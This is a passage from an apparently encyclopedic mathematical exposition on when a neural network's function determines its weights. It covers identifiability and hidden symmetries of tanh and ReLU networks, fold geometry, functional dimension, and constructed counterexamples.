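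The theorems assume that the function is known exactly, and this assumption is much harder to relax. The functions tanh(x) + tanh(1.001x) and 11 tanh(x) − 9 tanh(1.001x) come from irreducible networks with very different outgoing weights, yet they differ by less than 0.005 at every x. The theorems also do not provide a practical method for finding the weights. Vlačić and Bölcskei do not address reconstruction, and Fefferman's procedure requires the function's values at complex inputs, which nobody can measure directly.

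The weights must also lie outside an exceptional set. In the theorem for irreducible tanh networks, this set contains only weight settings with redundant neurons. These settings have larger equivalence classes with a different structure. Training may move weights toward this set, for example by shrinking a neuron's outgoing weights to zero. Petzka and colleagues note that special weight settings can have effects even when their conditions hold only approximately. A network close to one with a redundant neuron can still have a unique set of weights in the sense of the theorems, even though large changes to some of those weights barely alter its outputs.

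## Proofs that a ReLU network's function can determine its weights

The function of a ReLU network has folds, where its slope changes abruptly, but no poles. The positions of the folds, how much the slope changes at them, and how they bend where they cross can together determine the network's weights. For networks with one hidden layer, almost every parameter setting is identifiable. For deeper networks, the proofs show only that most architectures have some open set of identifiable settings, which stay identifiable after any small enough change to the weights.

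### Why ReLU networks need a different argument

The proofs for tanh extend the activation function to complex inputs, which works because tanh is analytic. ReLU is not analytic, because it is zero for all negative inputs but not for positive ones. A ReLU network's function is piecewise linear, which means that its input space divides into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region the function has the form Ax + c for a fixed matrix A and vector c.

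Outputs in one region therefore do not determine the outputs in the next, so determining a ReLU network's weights requires known outputs on both sides of every fold. For an irreducible tanh network, outputs on a small interval of inputs are enough.

Ramakrishnan (2026) points out in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* that earlier techniques for completely classifying symmetries required an analytic activation function. Ramakrishnan's proof instead relies on ReLU's lack of a derivative at zero.

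### Folds in a network with one hidden layer

A hidden neuron contributes v ReLU(w·x + b) to the output. It switches between off and on where w·x + b = 0. This set is a line if the network has two inputs, a plane if it has three, and in general a hyperplane, a flat set with one dimension fewer than the input space. On the off side, the neuron contributes nothing to the gradient (the vector of slopes in each input direction), and on the on side it contributes vw. Crossing the hyperplane at a right angle from off to on means moving in the direction w/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The slope in that direction changes by

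vw · w/‖w‖ = v‖w‖

This number is the gradient jump of the fold. For example, the neuron 2 ReLU(3x + 4y − 1) has a fold along the line 3x + 4y = 1. Its incoming weights have length √(9 + 16) = 5, so the jump is 2 × 5 = 10. Rescaling the neuron to 0.2 ReLU(30x + 40y − 10) does not move the line, and the jump is still 0.2 × 50 = 10. The function determines the product of incoming length and outgoing weight, but not the two factors separately. If several neurons share a hyperplane, Grillo and Montúfar show that the jump is the sum of their products v‖w‖, so the function does not determine the individual products.

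Suppose a network has n hidden neurons with n different hyperplanes and no zero outgoing weights, so its function has n folds. Any other parameter setting of the same architecture that computes this function must use exactly one neuron for each fold and produce the same gradient jump there. Two neurons with the same hyperplane have incoming weights and biases that are multiples of each other. If the multiple is positive, they differ only by a rescaling. If it is negative, they are active on opposite sides of the fold but can produce the same gradient jump. For example, at zero the slope of ReLU(x) goes from 0 to 1 and the slope of ReLU(−x) goes from −1 to 0, so both increase by 1.

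The slopes away from the folds usually settle which side is on. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, reversing a neuron changes the function by a linear term. Reversing every neuron in a set J subtracts

Σ vᵢ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), summed over the neurons i in J

The output bias can absorb the constant part of this expression, but no parameter can absorb the part that depends on x. The reversed network therefore computes the original function only if the vectors vᵢwᵢ of the neurons in J sum to zero. In the small network, these products are 6 and −1. No nonempty subset of them sums to zero, which agrees with the earlier check by hand that this setting is identifiable.

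Ramakrishnan proves a sufficient condition of this kind for networks with one output. No outgoing weight may be zero, no two neurons may share a hyperplane, and no combination of the vectors vᵢwᵢ with coefficients 0, 1 and −1 may equal zero unless all the coefficients are zero. If these requirements hold, every other setting with the same function lies in the orbit. The condition excludes some identifiable settings. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) fails it because the two products vᵢwᵢ are equal, so their difference is zero. Its weights are still identifiable because the function is flat on the far left, which is possible only if both neurons are off there.

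The main step of Ramakrishnan's proof plays the role that linear independence plays for tanh neurons. Ramakrishnan subtracts one network from another with the same function and merges the neurons that agree up to rescaling. The remaining neurons must add up to a function without kinks. If one of them had a hyperplane that no other neuron shared, some line would cross that hyperplane at a point away from all the others. Near that point, every other term would be linear, so the sum would have a kink, a contradiction. The remaining neurons must therefore form opposite pairs, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z), and the condition on the vectors vᵢwᵢ excludes those.

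A setting violates the condition only if it satisfies one of finitely many polynomial equations. The identifiable settings are therefore dense, and weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution are identifiable with probability one. Ramakrishnan extends the result to several outputs. According to Gegenfurtner and colleagues, Petzka and colleagues had already shown that generic settings with one hidden layer have only the standard symmetries. Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2023), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, describe that earlier theorem as requiring both of the networks being compared to satisfy its condition, whereas Ramakrishnan's requires only one of them to do so.

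For ReLU networks, "almost all" leaves out some irreducible networks, whereas for tanh it would include all of them. Ramakrishnan gives a network with three hidden neurons that computes the same function as a network outside its orbit, even though its three folds are different.

### How folds bend in deeper networks

In a deeper network, the input to a neuron is itself a piecewise linear function, so the neuron need not switch along a flat hyperplane. Consider a network with two inputs, two neurons in the first hidden layer and one in the second:

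f(x, y) = ReLU(ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − 1)

The first-layer neurons switch along the lines x = 0 and y = 0. The second-layer neuron switches where ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) = 1. If x and y are both positive, this is the diagonal segment x + y = 1 between (0, 1) and (1, 0). If x is negative, ReLU(x) is 0 and the equation becomes y = 1, which gives a horizontal half-line that ends at (0, 1). If y is negative, the equation becomes x = 1, which gives a vertical half-line that runs down from (1, 0). Researchers call the set of inputs at which a neuron switches its bent hyperplane, even in the first layer, where it is always straight.

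A neuron's bent hyperplane is perpendicular to the gradient of the neuron's weighted sum, and this gradient changes when an earlier neuron switches. In the example, the gradient is (0, 1) just to the left of (0, 1) and (1, 1) just to the right. The difference, (1, 0), is the connecting weight times the incoming weights of the first-layer neuron. Neurons in the same layer do not feed into each other, so neither of their bent hyperplanes bends where they cross. So if one of two bent hyperplanes bends where they cross, it belongs to the later layer.

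Parts of a bent hyperplane may produce no fold in the function. In the example, f is zero wherever the second-layer neuron is off, so the line x = 0 produces a fold only above y = 1. Three folds meet at (0, 1), running left, down to the right, and straight up. The function is constant on one side of the first two but on neither side of the vertical one, which identifies the vertical fold as the first-layer neuron's. If another second-layer neuron were on near that point, the lower part of x = 0 would also produce a fold. Four folds would then meet, and the two that form a straight line would belong to the first layer. Grillo and Montúfar prove that these rules identify the earlier layer at every such crossing for generic settings. They also give a nongeneric function with three folds, any one of which can come from the first layer while the other two come from the second.

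The bends also contain information about the weights:

- To the left of x = 0, the second-layer neuron's fold is horizontal, so its weighted sum does not depend on x there. The first-layer neuron must be off for negative x and on for positive x. The gradient jump alone could not settle this.
- Between (0, 1) and (1, 0), the fold runs at 45 degrees, so the weighted sum depends equally on x and y. If both first-layer neurons have incoming weights of length one, the two connecting weights are equal.
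- The fold passes through (0, 1), so the bias is minus the connecting weight. Only a positive scale remains free.

Rolnick and Kording (2020) turned this kind of reasoning into a procedure for recovering weights. It requires that every neuron's bent hyperplane cross those of all neurons in the adjacent layers, and that the crossings be visible in the function. Bends reveal which side of a neuron's hyperplane is active only if another hidden layer follows, so the procedure does not determine the active side for neurons in the last hidden layer.

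Grillo and Montúfar resolve this ambiguity as they do for one hidden layer, using the linear term that a reversal adds. In a deep network, this term is a product of weight matrices without the rows and columns of inactive neurons. Their definition of a generic setting requires every such product to have the highest possible rank, so the term cannot be zero and the reversal changes the function. The same requirement ensures that a fold disappears from the function only where an entire layer is off. Elsewhere, its gradient jump is the length of the gradient of the neuron's weighted sum, multiplied by the neuron's effect on the output. The jump can vary along a single bent hyperplane. In the example, it is 1 on the horizontal part and √2 on the diagonal.

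Crossings can also show how deep a network is. If one fold bends at a second, and the second bends at a third, their neurons must lie in three different layers. Grillo and Montúfar use such chains to study architectures in which the input and every hidden layer have width at least two. They show that each such architecture has an open set of settings whose functions no shallower network with generic weights can compute, however wide. The theorem does not rule out shallower networks with nongeneric weights.

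### Which deep architectures have identifiable settings

Theorems about deep ReLU networks differ in which architectures they cover and which alternative parameter settings they exclude. Some show that only settings in the orbit compute the same function. Others exclude only generic alternatives, or only those that satisfy the theorem's own geometric conditions. Grillo and Montúfar sort the earlier literature this way and warn that the weaker results do not imply the stronger ones, because a setting that violates the conditions might compute the same function.

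The first proof covered networks whose layers never get wider. For every such architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer, *Functional vs. parametric equivalence of ReLU networks* (Phuong and Lampert, 2020) constructs an explicit setting. Any generic setting with the same function lies in its orbit. This is true even if the two functions are only known to agree on a bounded open set of inputs chosen in advance, because the construction can place the necessary folds inside that set. The same result holds for an open set of settings around the constructed one.

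Bona-Pellissier and colleagues give conditions that apply to particular networks of this shape. A network satisfies them on a set of inputs Ω if four requirements hold in every hidden layer:

1. The rows of the weight matrix are linearly independent. This forces each layer to be no wider than the one before it, but for such widths it excludes only a negligible set of matrices.
2. Each neuron switches somewhere in the interior of the set of values that reach its layer from Ω.
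3. Wherever a neuron switches, the later layers pass on its effect to the output.
4. The folds from later layers do not together contain an entire hyperplane within the relevant set.

The fourth requirement identifies the first layer, because only that layer's neurons can then produce folds that run straight across Ω. Once the first layer's weights are known up to the standard symmetries, its outputs become the inputs of a shorter network, and the process repeats. If two networks of the same architecture satisfy the conditions and agree on Ω, permutation and rescaling turn one into the other, so they also agree outside Ω. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues conclude that if such a network generated the training data, any other network that satisfies the conditions and predicts perfectly on the whole data distribution must have the same weights up to the standard symmetries. The theorem requires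 Ω to have a nonempty interior, so a finite dataset is not enough.

In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) study architectures in which no hidden layer is narrower than the input. They give each new neuron positive incoming weights and a sufficiently negative bias, like the second-layer neuron with the sum ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − 1. In the space of the previous layer's outputs, such a neuron's hyperplane cuts every coordinate axis on the positive side, so it meets every ray from the origin through nonnegative values. Grigsby and colleagues use this to make the new bent hyperplanes cross all those of the previous layer. They then apply Rolnick and Kording's theorem to conclude that a set of parameter settings with positive volume has no hidden symmetries.

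Grillo and Montúfar identify two gaps in this argument. Rolnick and Kording's theorem rules out only other networks that satisfy the same crossing and visibility conditions. The construction also does not guarantee that the crossings are visible, because a later layer may be completely off around them, making the function constant there.

In May 2026, Grillo and Montúfar closed both gaps and removed most of the restrictions on width. They proved that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer has a nonempty open set of settings that are identifiable with no restriction on the alternative settings. The theorem implies the conclusion of Grigsby and colleagues for networks with two or more inputs. It also covers architectures that neither earlier approach could handle, such as three inputs followed by hidden layers of width 4, 2 and 4.

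The proof constructs the layers one at a time inside a bounded region of the input space. The first layer's hyperplanes are almost parallel, so they cut the region into slices without meeting inside it. Its neurons are oriented so that at least one is on at every point. This keeps the layer's output from being constant on any slice, which would hide the folds of later layers there. If we choose one point on each of the n hyperplanes, the first layer maps them to n points in its n-dimensional output space, and some hyperplane passes through all of them. A second-layer neuron that switches along this hyperplane has a fold that crosses every first-layer fold. Slightly shifted and tilted copies of the hyperplane give the other second-layer neurons. The proof then repeats these steps for the next layer inside a single slice, where the first layer acts linearly. Small changes to the weights preserve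 the crossings and keep them visible, so the construction produces an open set of weight settings.

Two further steps establish identifiability. First, among generic settings, the function determines which folds are visible and which bend. Any other generic setting that computes the same function must therefore have the same crossings, so the recovery theorem applies to it. Second, the nongeneric settings form a set of lower dimension than the full parameter space, even after discounting the standard symmetries, so their functions are too few to include all those from the open set. Discarding the settings whose functions can also be computed by a nongeneric setting leaves a smaller open set in which every setting is identifiable.

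| Result | Architectures | Settings covered | Alternatives excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramakrishnan | One hidden layer, any widths | Almost all | All outside the orbit |
| Phuong and Lampert | Widths never increase; input and hidden widths at least 2 | Some open set | Generic ones |
| Bona-Pellissier and colleagues | Widths never increase from input to last hidden layer | Those that satisfy four conditions | Those that satisfy the same conditions |
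| Grigsby and colleagues | No hidden layer narrower than the input | Some set of positive volume | Those with the required visible crossings |
| Grillo and Montúfar | Input and hidden widths at least 2 | Some open set | All outside the orbit |

Layers with a single neuron remain an open case. Everything after such a layer depends on one number, so later folds cannot cross in the way the proof requires. It may still be possible to recover where the folds are, but not which neuron produced each one. Grillo and Montúfar conjecture that some of these architectures have no identifiable parameter settings, though they call this speculative.

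### Path products and functional dimension

A different approach is to compare a setting only with those near it. The setting is locally identifiable if every nearby setting with the same function is a rescaling of it. Stock and Gribonval (2023), whom Bona-Pellissier and colleagues credit with a breakthrough on this question, describe a network by its paths instead of its individual weights. A path starts at an input or a bias, passes through one neuron in each later hidden layer and ends at an output. The path product is the product of the weights along the path, multiplied by the bias if the path starts at one.

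Rescaling a neuron multiplies one factor of every path product through it by λ and divides the next factor by λ, so the product stays the same. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the output is a sum over the paths whose neurons are all on, so it is linear in the path products. At x = 1, both neurons of the small network are on. The paths from the input have products 3 × 2 = 6 and 1 × (−1) = −1, and the paths from the biases have products −1 × 2 = −2 and 2 × (−1) = −2. These four products add up to the network's output, 1.

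This description turns a question about a complicated function of the weights into one about linear equations. Stock and Gribonval give a necessary and sufficient condition for there to be a finite set of inputs whose exact outputs distinguish a setting of the weights from all nearby settings except rescaled copies. They also bound the number of inputs. Unlike the theorem of Bona-Pellissier and colleagues, this result needs only finitely many inputs, but it does not rule out equivalent settings farther away.

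The functional dimension of a network at a given setting of its weights and biases is the number of independent directions in which small changes to them change the function. Any finite set of inputs gives a matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to every weight and bias. The rank of this matrix is the number of independent directions in which small changes affect the outputs on those inputs, and the functional dimension is the highest rank over all finite sets of inputs. The functional dimension of an architecture is the highest value over all its settings.

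Each hidden neuron has one rescaling direction, along which the function does not change. The functional dimension therefore cannot exceed the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. Permutations do not lower the bound, because they jump from one setting to another and provide no continuous direction. Grillo and Montúfar prove that every architecture with input and hidden widths of at least two reaches the bound:

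functional dimension = number of parameters − number of hidden neurons

For widths 2, 3 and 1, the network has 2 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 9 weights and 3 + 1 = 4 biases, which makes 13 parameters. Subtracting the three hidden neurons gives 10. The folds account for the same number. Each of the three fold lines needs two numbers, one for its direction and one for its position, each fold has one gradient jump, and the output bias adds one more, so the total is 6 + 3 + 1 = 10. (Grigsby and colleagues omit the output bias from their networks, so their count for these widths is 9.)

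The rescaling directions make up a small share of the parameters in wide networks. A network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and 10 outputs has 89,610 parameters and a maximum functional dimension of 89,410. At parameter settings that reach this maximum, only 200 directions are redundant, about 0.2% of the total.

Individual settings can have a lower functional dimension than their architecture. *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) introduced the concept and showed that it varies across parameter space. A setting with the full dimension may still have equivalents outside its orbit, as long as they do not form a continuous family with it. Grillo and Montúfar's formula follows from the existence of an open set of identifiable settings, but the formula alone does not imply that any setting is identifiable.

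### Some settings, almost all settings and all settings

Every ReLU architecture with a hidden layer has some unidentifiable settings, because setting a neuron's outgoing weights to zero makes it redundant. These settings form a negligible set when there is one hidden layer, but not when there are two or more. For example, if a neuron in the second hidden layer has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias, it is never on, because the first layer's outputs are never negative. Changing its incoming weights slightly then has no effect on the function. Settings with such a neuron fill an open region of parameter space, so it cannot be true that almost all settings of a deep ReLU architecture are identifiable.

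This region is small in wide networks. If the signs are random and independent, a second-layer neuron with two incoming weights and a bias has a one in eight chance that all three are negative. For a neuron with 100 incoming weights and a bias, the chance that all are negative is about 4 × 10⁻³¹. Identifiability can also fail without redundant neurons, since Grillo and Montúfar construct open sets of irreducible settings that are not identifiable.

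If one generic parameter setting of a polynomial network is identifiable, then all generic settings are. In a deep ReLU network, however, different regions of parameter space have different patterns of crossings and hidden folds, so a proof for one region does not apply to the others. Grillo and Montúfar list the volume of the identifiable set as an open question. Their construction relies on almost parallel hyperplanes in every layer, and the theorem gives no lower bound on how much of parameter space the resulting open set fills.

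## Constructed networks whose equivalence classes are larger

A tanh network's equivalence class is larger than its orbit only if the network has redundant neurons. Some ReLU networks have hidden symmetries even though no network with fewer neurons computes the same function. With two or more hidden layers, such networks can fill open regions of parameter space.

### Spare neurons

The tanh network 2 tanh(3x − 1) − tanh(x + 2) needs both of its neurons, but a larger architecture can compute the same function with a third. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, credits Fukumizu and Amari with an early catalogue of the ways to add such a neuron. The new neuron can have outgoing weight zero, it can have incoming weight zero and add a constant that the output bias subtracts, or it can copy an existing neuron, with the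 original outgoing weight split between the two.

A tanh neuron's copy may also have the signs of all its parameters reversed. Apart from this sign reversal, these changes don't depend on tanh, and Ramakrishnan points out that they work for almost any activation function.

Several spare neurons can also cancel as a group. The three neurons in 5 tanh(7x + 3) − 2 tanh(7x + 3) − 3 tanh(7x + 3) add nothing to the output, and this stays true if any other pair of numbers replaces the 7 and the 3 in all three. Deleting only one of the neurons would change the function, but deleting all three would not.

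Farrugia-Roberts uses such groups to describe the whole equivalence class of any tanh network with one hidden layer. In every member of the class, each neuron that the function needs appears as a group of one or more copies, whose outgoing weights add up to the required value once their signs agree. The remaining neurons either have zero incoming weights, in which case the output bias offsets their constant outputs, or belong to groups whose outputs cancel. A neuron with zero outgoing weight counts as a cancelling group of one. Each way of sorting the neurons into groups gives a set of networks with its own free parameters, and the class is the union of these sets. If the function needs every neuron, each group has one member and only the order and signs of the neurons can change, as in Sussmann's theorem.

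### Paths between equivalent settings

The eight settings of the two-neuron tanh network are isolated points. Adding a third neuron makes them part of a single connected set. Farrugia-Roberts proves that, in a reducible tanh network with one hidden layer, a path of finitely many straight segments connects any two equivalent settings without changing the function.

The main step moves a neuron's parameters into a slot whose parameters are all zero. For example, a network might start with the neurons (2, 3, −1), (−1, 1, 2) and (0, 0, 0), where each triple gives the outgoing weight, incoming weight and bias.

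1. Move the third neuron's incoming weight and bias from 0 and 0 to 3 and −1. Its outgoing weight is zero, so the function does not change.
2. Lower the first neuron's outgoing weight from 2 to 0 while raising the third's from 0 to 2. The two neurons are now copies, and their outgoing weights always add up to 2.
3. Move the first neuron's incoming weight and bias to zero.

The first place is now empty. Three such moves swap two neurons, using the empty place as temporary storage. Two moves flip a neuron's signs. The first takes it to the empty place and reverses its signs, and the second brings it back without reversing them again. Halfway through the first move, the two neurons are tanh(3x − 1) and −tanh(−3x + 1), which still add up to 2 tanh(3x − 1).

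With more empty places, many of these moves can happen at once. If a function needs at most half of the available neurons, any two parameter settings that compute it are connected by a path of at most seven segments, however wide the layer is. The odd-numbered segments change only outgoing weights and the output bias, while the even-numbered ones change only the incoming weights and biases of neurons whose outgoing weights are zero at that point. In a layer of 100 neurons, there are more than 10¹⁰⁸ ways to place and sign 50 distinct neurons, and at most seven segments separate any two of them.

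Moving a neuron into an empty place does not depend on tanh either. Adding a third neuron to the small ReLU network would join the two separate sheets of its orbit. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek et al., 2021) extended the idea to deeper networks. If a network has the fewest neurons that can compute its function, its permuted copies are separate, and adding one neuron to each hidden layer is enough to join them all.

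### Reversing ReLU neurons

The identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z means that reversing a neuron, by changing the signs of its incoming weights and bias but not of its outgoing weights, changes the function only by a linear term. Two smooth relatives of ReLU satisfy the same identity. For GELU,

zΦ(z) − (−z)Φ(−z) = z(Φ(z) + Φ(−z)) = z

because the probabilities Φ(z) and Φ(−z) add up to one. The same calculation works for SiLU, which multiplies z by sigmoid(z). All three functions are the sum of z/2 and a function that has the same value at z and −z.

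Ramakrishnan constructs a pair of networks in which the linear terms of several reversed neurons cancel. Both have two inputs and three hidden neurons:

f₁(x, y) = ReLU(x + y − 2) + ReLU(−x − 1) + ReLU(−y − 1) − 6

f₂(x, y) = ReLU(−x − y + 2) + ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(y + 1) − 10

Every neuron of the second network is the reverse of a neuron of the first. By the identity, the difference between the two functions is

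f₁ − f₂ = (x + y − 2) + (−x − 1) + (−y − 1) − 6 + 10 = 0

The terms in x and y cancel, and the change in the output bias from −6 to −10 offsets the remaining −4. No permutation or positive rescaling turns one network into the other, because rescaling cannot change the sign of an incoming weight. Neither network has a redundant neuron, since the function has three different folds. At the origin, all three neurons of the first network are off and all three of the second are on, yet both networks output −6. The two networks also agree if GELU or SiLU replaces ReLU, because the proof uses only the identity. Permutation is the only standard symmetry of GELU networks, but they also have hidden symmetries at special parameter settings.

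What makes the pair work is that the products of outgoing and incoming weights sum to zero over the reversed neurons:

1·(1, 1) + 1·(−1, 0) + 1·(0, −1) = (0, 0)

If the network has several outputs, the sum must be zero for each one. A second output with outgoing weights 1, 2 and 3 would rule out this reversal, because its sum is (−1, −2). Only a negligible set of settings meets the condition exactly, but if the sum is close to zero, the reversal changes the function only slightly. For example, if the first weight of the first neuron were 1.01 instead of 1, reversing all three neurons would change the function by 0.01x.

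The identity can also produce a continuous family. For every number t,

ReLU(x − t) − ReLU(t − x) + t = x

This network needs both neurons, since a single ReLU neuron cannot compute a straight line over all inputs. Its two folds cancel at x = t, so the function does not determine t. Ramakrishnan proves that in networks with one hidden layer, once zero outgoing weights, constant neurons and duplicate neurons are excluded, every remaining hidden symmetry comes from this identity.

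The three-neuron pair is also a counterexample to a lemma in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, by Grigsby and colleagues. The lemma gives conditions under which permutation and positive rescaling produce every equivalent setting, and according to Ramakrishnan, the first network satisfies all of them. The conditions concern where folds lie, how they cross and whether they are visible, none of which depends on which side of a fold is active. Grillo and Montúfar confirm the counterexample, which does not affect their own theorem because their definition of generic settings excludes such cancellations. Ramakrishnan leaves open whether the lemma's conditions at least exclude a continuous family of equivalents around the setting.

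### Dead and always-on neurons

Later layers receive only nonnegative inputs, so the signs of their weights can be enough to enlarge the equivalence class. For example, a neuron whose incoming weights and bias are all negative is dead, meaning it always outputs zero, so its outgoing weights can take any values without changing the network's function.

A later-layer neuron whose incoming weights and bias are all positive is always on. If a and b are the outputs of two neurons in the first hidden layer, two examples are

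p = ReLU(2a + b + 1) and q = ReLU(a + 3b + 1)

For these neurons ReLU has no effect, and one can blend them as in a linear network. Replace p with p + sq, which has incoming weights 2 + s and 1 + 3s and bias 1 + s. If p and q have outgoing weights v and u, change u to u − sv. The output stays the same, because

v(p + sq) + (u − sv)q = vp + uq

This works for every s ≥ −1/3. Below −1/3, the weight 1 + 3s is negative, so the new neuron switches off for some values of a and b. Even one always-on neuron allows a change that the standard symmetries do not produce. Raising its bias from 1 to 5 and lowering the output bias by 4v leaves the network's function unchanged.

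Always-on neurons can also absorb the linear terms that reversals produce. For any a ≥ 0 and any v,

ReLU(a − 1) + v ReLU(a + 1) = ReLU(1 − a) + (v + 1) ReLU(a + 1) − 2

Here the first neuron reverses, and the always-on neuron's outgoing weight increases by one to compensate. Gegenfurtner and colleagues give conditions under which such reversals are possible for generic settings without redundant neurons. If a layer has as many always-on neurons as it has incoming values, and the network has at least that many outputs, one can reverse any selection of the layer's other neurons. Unlike in the three-neuron pair, the reversal requires no coincidence among the weights.

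This depends on the range of values that reach a layer. In the first hidden layer, neurons with nonzero incoming weights can be dead or always on if the inputs are never negative, as with pixel brightness, but not if the inputs can be any real numbers.

### Networks with two hidden layers

*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, whose title counts the output layer, adds a kind of hidden symmetry that involves two layers at once. Changing one sign in the earlier example of a bent hyperplane gives

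g(x, y) = ReLU(ReLU(x) − ReLU(y) − 1)

The first neuron switches on at x = 0, but the second-layer neuron stays off until x is greater than 1. The function is therefore constant around the line x = 0 and has no fold there. Since the fold is invisible, its position is free. For every t ≥ −1,

g(x, y) = ReLU(ReLU(x + t) − ReLU(y) − 1 − t)

At x = 5 and y = 2, the original network gives 5 − 2 − 1 = 2, and with t = 3 the new one gives 8 − 2 − 4 = 2. The first neuron's threshold can be anywhere at or below x = 1. With t = −2 the threshold would be at x = 2 and the second-layer bias would be positive, so the output at the origin would be 1 instead of 0.

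When the second hidden layer has more than one neuron, the fold stays invisible only if every neuron in that layer has a positive weight from the same first-layer neuron, negative weights from all the other first-layer neurons, and a negative bias. Gegenfurtner and colleagues show that the bias of the first-layer neuron with positive outgoing weights can then vary within a range, while its incoming weights are fixed up to scale. The second-layer neurons produce at least two visible folds parallel to the invisible one, and these determine its direction.

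A second-layer neuron on its own gives less information, and even the direction is then ambiguous. Reversing the second neuron of g and adjusting the first gives

g(x, y) = ReLU(ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(−y) − 1)

At x = 5 and y = −3, both forms give 4. The first neuron responds only to x in the original form, but to the difference between x and y in the new one. If the first hidden layer has n neurons, there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ such variants, one for each choice of which other neurons to reverse, and the threshold can vary continuously in each of them.

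Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove that, for generic settings, these are the only exceptions when the first hidden layer has at least two neurons and no more neurons than there are inputs. A generic setting of such a network fails to be identifiable exactly when its second hidden layer has one of three patterns of signs:

| Signs in the second hidden layer | Effect | What can change |
|---|---|---|
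| Some neuron has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias | The neuron is dead | All of its weights |
| Some neuron has only positive incoming weights and a positive bias | The neuron is always on | Its bias, and its incoming weights if it can blend with another always-on neuron |
| All neurons have a positive weight from the same first-layer neuron, and all other weights and biases are negative | One first-layer fold is invisible | The position of that fold; if there is only one second-layer neuron, also the direction |

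Identifiability does not depend on the sizes of the weights, or on the first layer's weights or the output weights at all. This makes it possible to calculate what share of parameter space is identifiable, which Grillo and Montúfar's theorem does not determine. With two neurons in each hidden layer, 34 of the 64 possible sign patterns (53%) give identifiable settings, and with ten neurons in each, about 99% do.

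The classification also leads to a test of whether two generic settings compute the same function, which runs in time polynomial in the size of the network. The test first removes dead neurons and reads the signs in the second layer. If every fold is visible, the first layers must match up to permutation and rescaling, and the test then compares the second layers' folds, the gradient jumps at those folds, and the linear function on one region. If a fold is invisible, the test matches all the other first-layer neurons and solves for the single number t that would relate the biases. When there is only one second-layer neuron, the matching also determines which of the matched neurons are reversed, so the test does not need to try all 2ⁿ⁻¹ variants.

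The restriction on width matters because a first layer no wider than the input can produce every combination of nonnegative outputs. A wider layer cannot, so the signs of the weights alone no longer determine whether a second-layer neuron is always on. For example, with one input x and the neurons a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(x + 1), b is never smaller than a. The second-layer neuron ReLU(b − a + 1) is therefore always on, although one of its weights is negative. Gegenfurtner and colleagues expect the number of cases to grow exponentially for networks with a wider first layer.

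Nongeneric settings can leave even the order of the layers undetermined. The function with three folds that Grillo and Montúfar use to show this has, among others, these two forms:

−ReLU(ReLU(x) − ReLU(y) − 1) + ReLU(ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(y) − 1)

−ReLU(ReLU(y + 1) − ReLU(−x + 2y + 1) − 1)

Both forms give −2 at x = 5 and y = 2. The folds are three rays that start at (1, 0). In the first form, the first hidden layer produces the ray along y = 0. In the second form, the second hidden layer produces that ray, and the first hidden layer produces the ray along 2y = x − 1. The second form uses one fewer neuron, even though no neuron in the first form can be removed or merged. Unlike a tanh network with one hidden layer, a deep ReLU network can therefore be irreducible without being the smallest network that computes its function.

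### Redundancy that no pair of adjacent layers shows

Usevich and colleagues established finite identifiability for polynomial networks by examining two consecutive weight layers at a time. Gegenfurtner and colleagues show that examining pairs of layers is not enough for ReLU networks. They construct networks with three hidden layers in which the first and second layers together are identifiable, and so are the second and third, but the whole network is not.

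The construction limits the values that reach the third layer. Let the first layer compute a₁ = ReLU(x) and a₂ = ReLU(y), and let the next two layers compute

b₁ = ReLU(3 − a₁ − 2a₂) and b₂ = ReLU(2 − 2a₁ − a₂)

c₁ = ReLU(20 − b₁ − 2b₂) and c₂ = ReLU(20 − 2b₁ − b₂)

The third-layer neurons have both positive and negative parameters, so they can't be identified as dead or always on from their signs alone. Both would switch off if b₁ and b₂ were large enough. This does happen when the second and third layers are considered on their own, because their inputs a₁ and a₂ can then be negative. In the full network, however, a₁ and a₂ are never negative, so b₁ is at most 3 and b₂ at most 2. Then c₁ is at least 13 and c₂ at least 12, so both neurons are always on and one can blend them freely.

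This remains true under small changes to the weights, so the exceptions again fill an open region. Finding such a redundancy requires knowing which combinations of values the earlier layers can produce. Comparing each layer's weights with those of its neighbors would miss it.

### Irreducible networks with continuous hidden symmetries

Removing a dead neuron from a network may make the rest identifiable. This always works for tanh networks, but Grillo and Montúfar prove that it does not always work for deep ReLU networks. Their theorem covers architectures with at least two hidden layers, at least two neurons in every layer including the input and output, and at least four in the last hidden layer. Each of these architectures has an open set of parameter settings in which every setting has a continuous family of hidden symmetries, although no narrower network of the same depth computes the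 same function.

The construction starts with the layers that Grillo and Montúfar used for identifiable settings and changes only the last hidden layer. Two neurons in that layer have positive incoming weights and positive biases, so they are always on. The layer's other neurons have folds that cross those of the previous layer, so the function determines all the earlier layers. The two always-on neurons produce no folds, and one can blend them in the same way as p and q above.

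A network can need neurons that only compute a linear function. Grillo and Montúfar explain why in an appendix, for networks with one hidden layer and a bounded region of inputs. Each visible fold needs its own neuron, and subtracting those neurons from the function leaves a linear map. A neuron that stays on throughout the region can contribute only a map of rank one, in which all outputs vary in proportion to a single combination of the inputs. If the remaining map has rank two for every orientation of the folding neurons, the network needs two more neurons. The function determines the sum of these two neurons' linear maps, but not the individual maps.

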